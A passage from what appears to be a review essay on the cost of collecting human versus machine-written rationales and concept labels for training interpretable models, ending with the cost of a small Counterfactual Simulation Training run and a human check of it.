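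Asking people only about selected examples can also reduce the amount of human labeling. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts with concept labels from a model that processes images and text, and corrects them with a few human labels. People first label 40 images. A Gaussian process spreads these labels to similar images and estimates where it is still uncertain. People then label the most uncertain concepts. Choosing concepts at random was also competitive, so most of the reduction probably comes from spreading each human label to similar images.

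Selecting which examples to annotate can also reduce the time needed to collect plain labels. *Learning What Matters* trains on a chosen 20% of a dataset and estimates that this would reduce annotation from 1,902 hours to 380. A fair comparison of highlights with plain labels therefore has to select examples carefully for both. If a study does so only for the highlights and picks the labeled examples at random, a benefit of selection may be mistaken for a benefit of highlights.

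### Reasons written by machines

Machines can also write the reasons, which reduces $t_R$ to almost nothing. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) used a program to highlight reviews and found, to its authors' surprise, that these highlights helped just as much as human ones. The success of the word lists in *ER-TEST* fits this result, since much of what people mark for sentiment is common knowledge that a program can look up.

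Recent results on narrower questions are encouraging. In a 2026 blind comparison by Madsen and colleagues, machine-written concept names beat human ones. In 2025, the Qwen team trained better checkers on a strong language model's judgements of individual steps than on automatic scores. But neither Shi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained on both human and machine-written reasons for the same examples, so we can't tell from their studies which kind is better. A fair test would train the same model on the same examples twice, once with each kind of reason.

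Saving money on machine labelling also lowers quality. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a language model that can read images to label up to 1,000 images for each concept, since labelling the full dataset was too expensive even by machine. It shows the model 25 images at a time in a grid, which is much cheaper than showing them singly but slightly less accurate.

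Who wrote a reason may matter for predictability, even though it doesn't matter for accuracy as long as the reason is right. A clerk's highlight contains information about both the task and the evidence she expects the sorter to use. A language model's highlight may be just as correct but mark evidence she would never have considered, such as a typical order of phrases in complaints. Training on it could make the sorter more accurate but harder for her to predict. Reasons from the intended users are hardest to replace when several kinds of evidence would give the right answer but the users expect the sorter to use a particular kind.

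### A training run for $6.25

The cheapest procedure in this field, a small version of Counterfactual Simulation Training from Hase and Potts, involves no people. It costs about $6.25, takes two and a half hours, and trains gpt-oss-20b for two rounds on 800 general-knowledge questions with hints. On 800 test questions, the G-mean, which measures how well a simulator can tell whether a hint changed the answer, rose from 0.47 to 0.82. This result comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

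The price covers only computing, because programs and language models carry out every step. Nobody says which evidence should count, checks the reasoning or tries to predict an answer. The benchmark's correct answers came from people, but the training barely uses those answers because it does not reward correctness.

A human check would be affordable if the gain were large. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes about 80 guesses. At two minutes per guess, which leaves time to read the reasoning, that is less than three hours of work. Joshi and colleagues say their crowdworkers earned more than $16 an hour, and at $16 an hour the check would cost about $43. That is about seven times the cost of the training, but a developer needs to run the check only once for a finished model.
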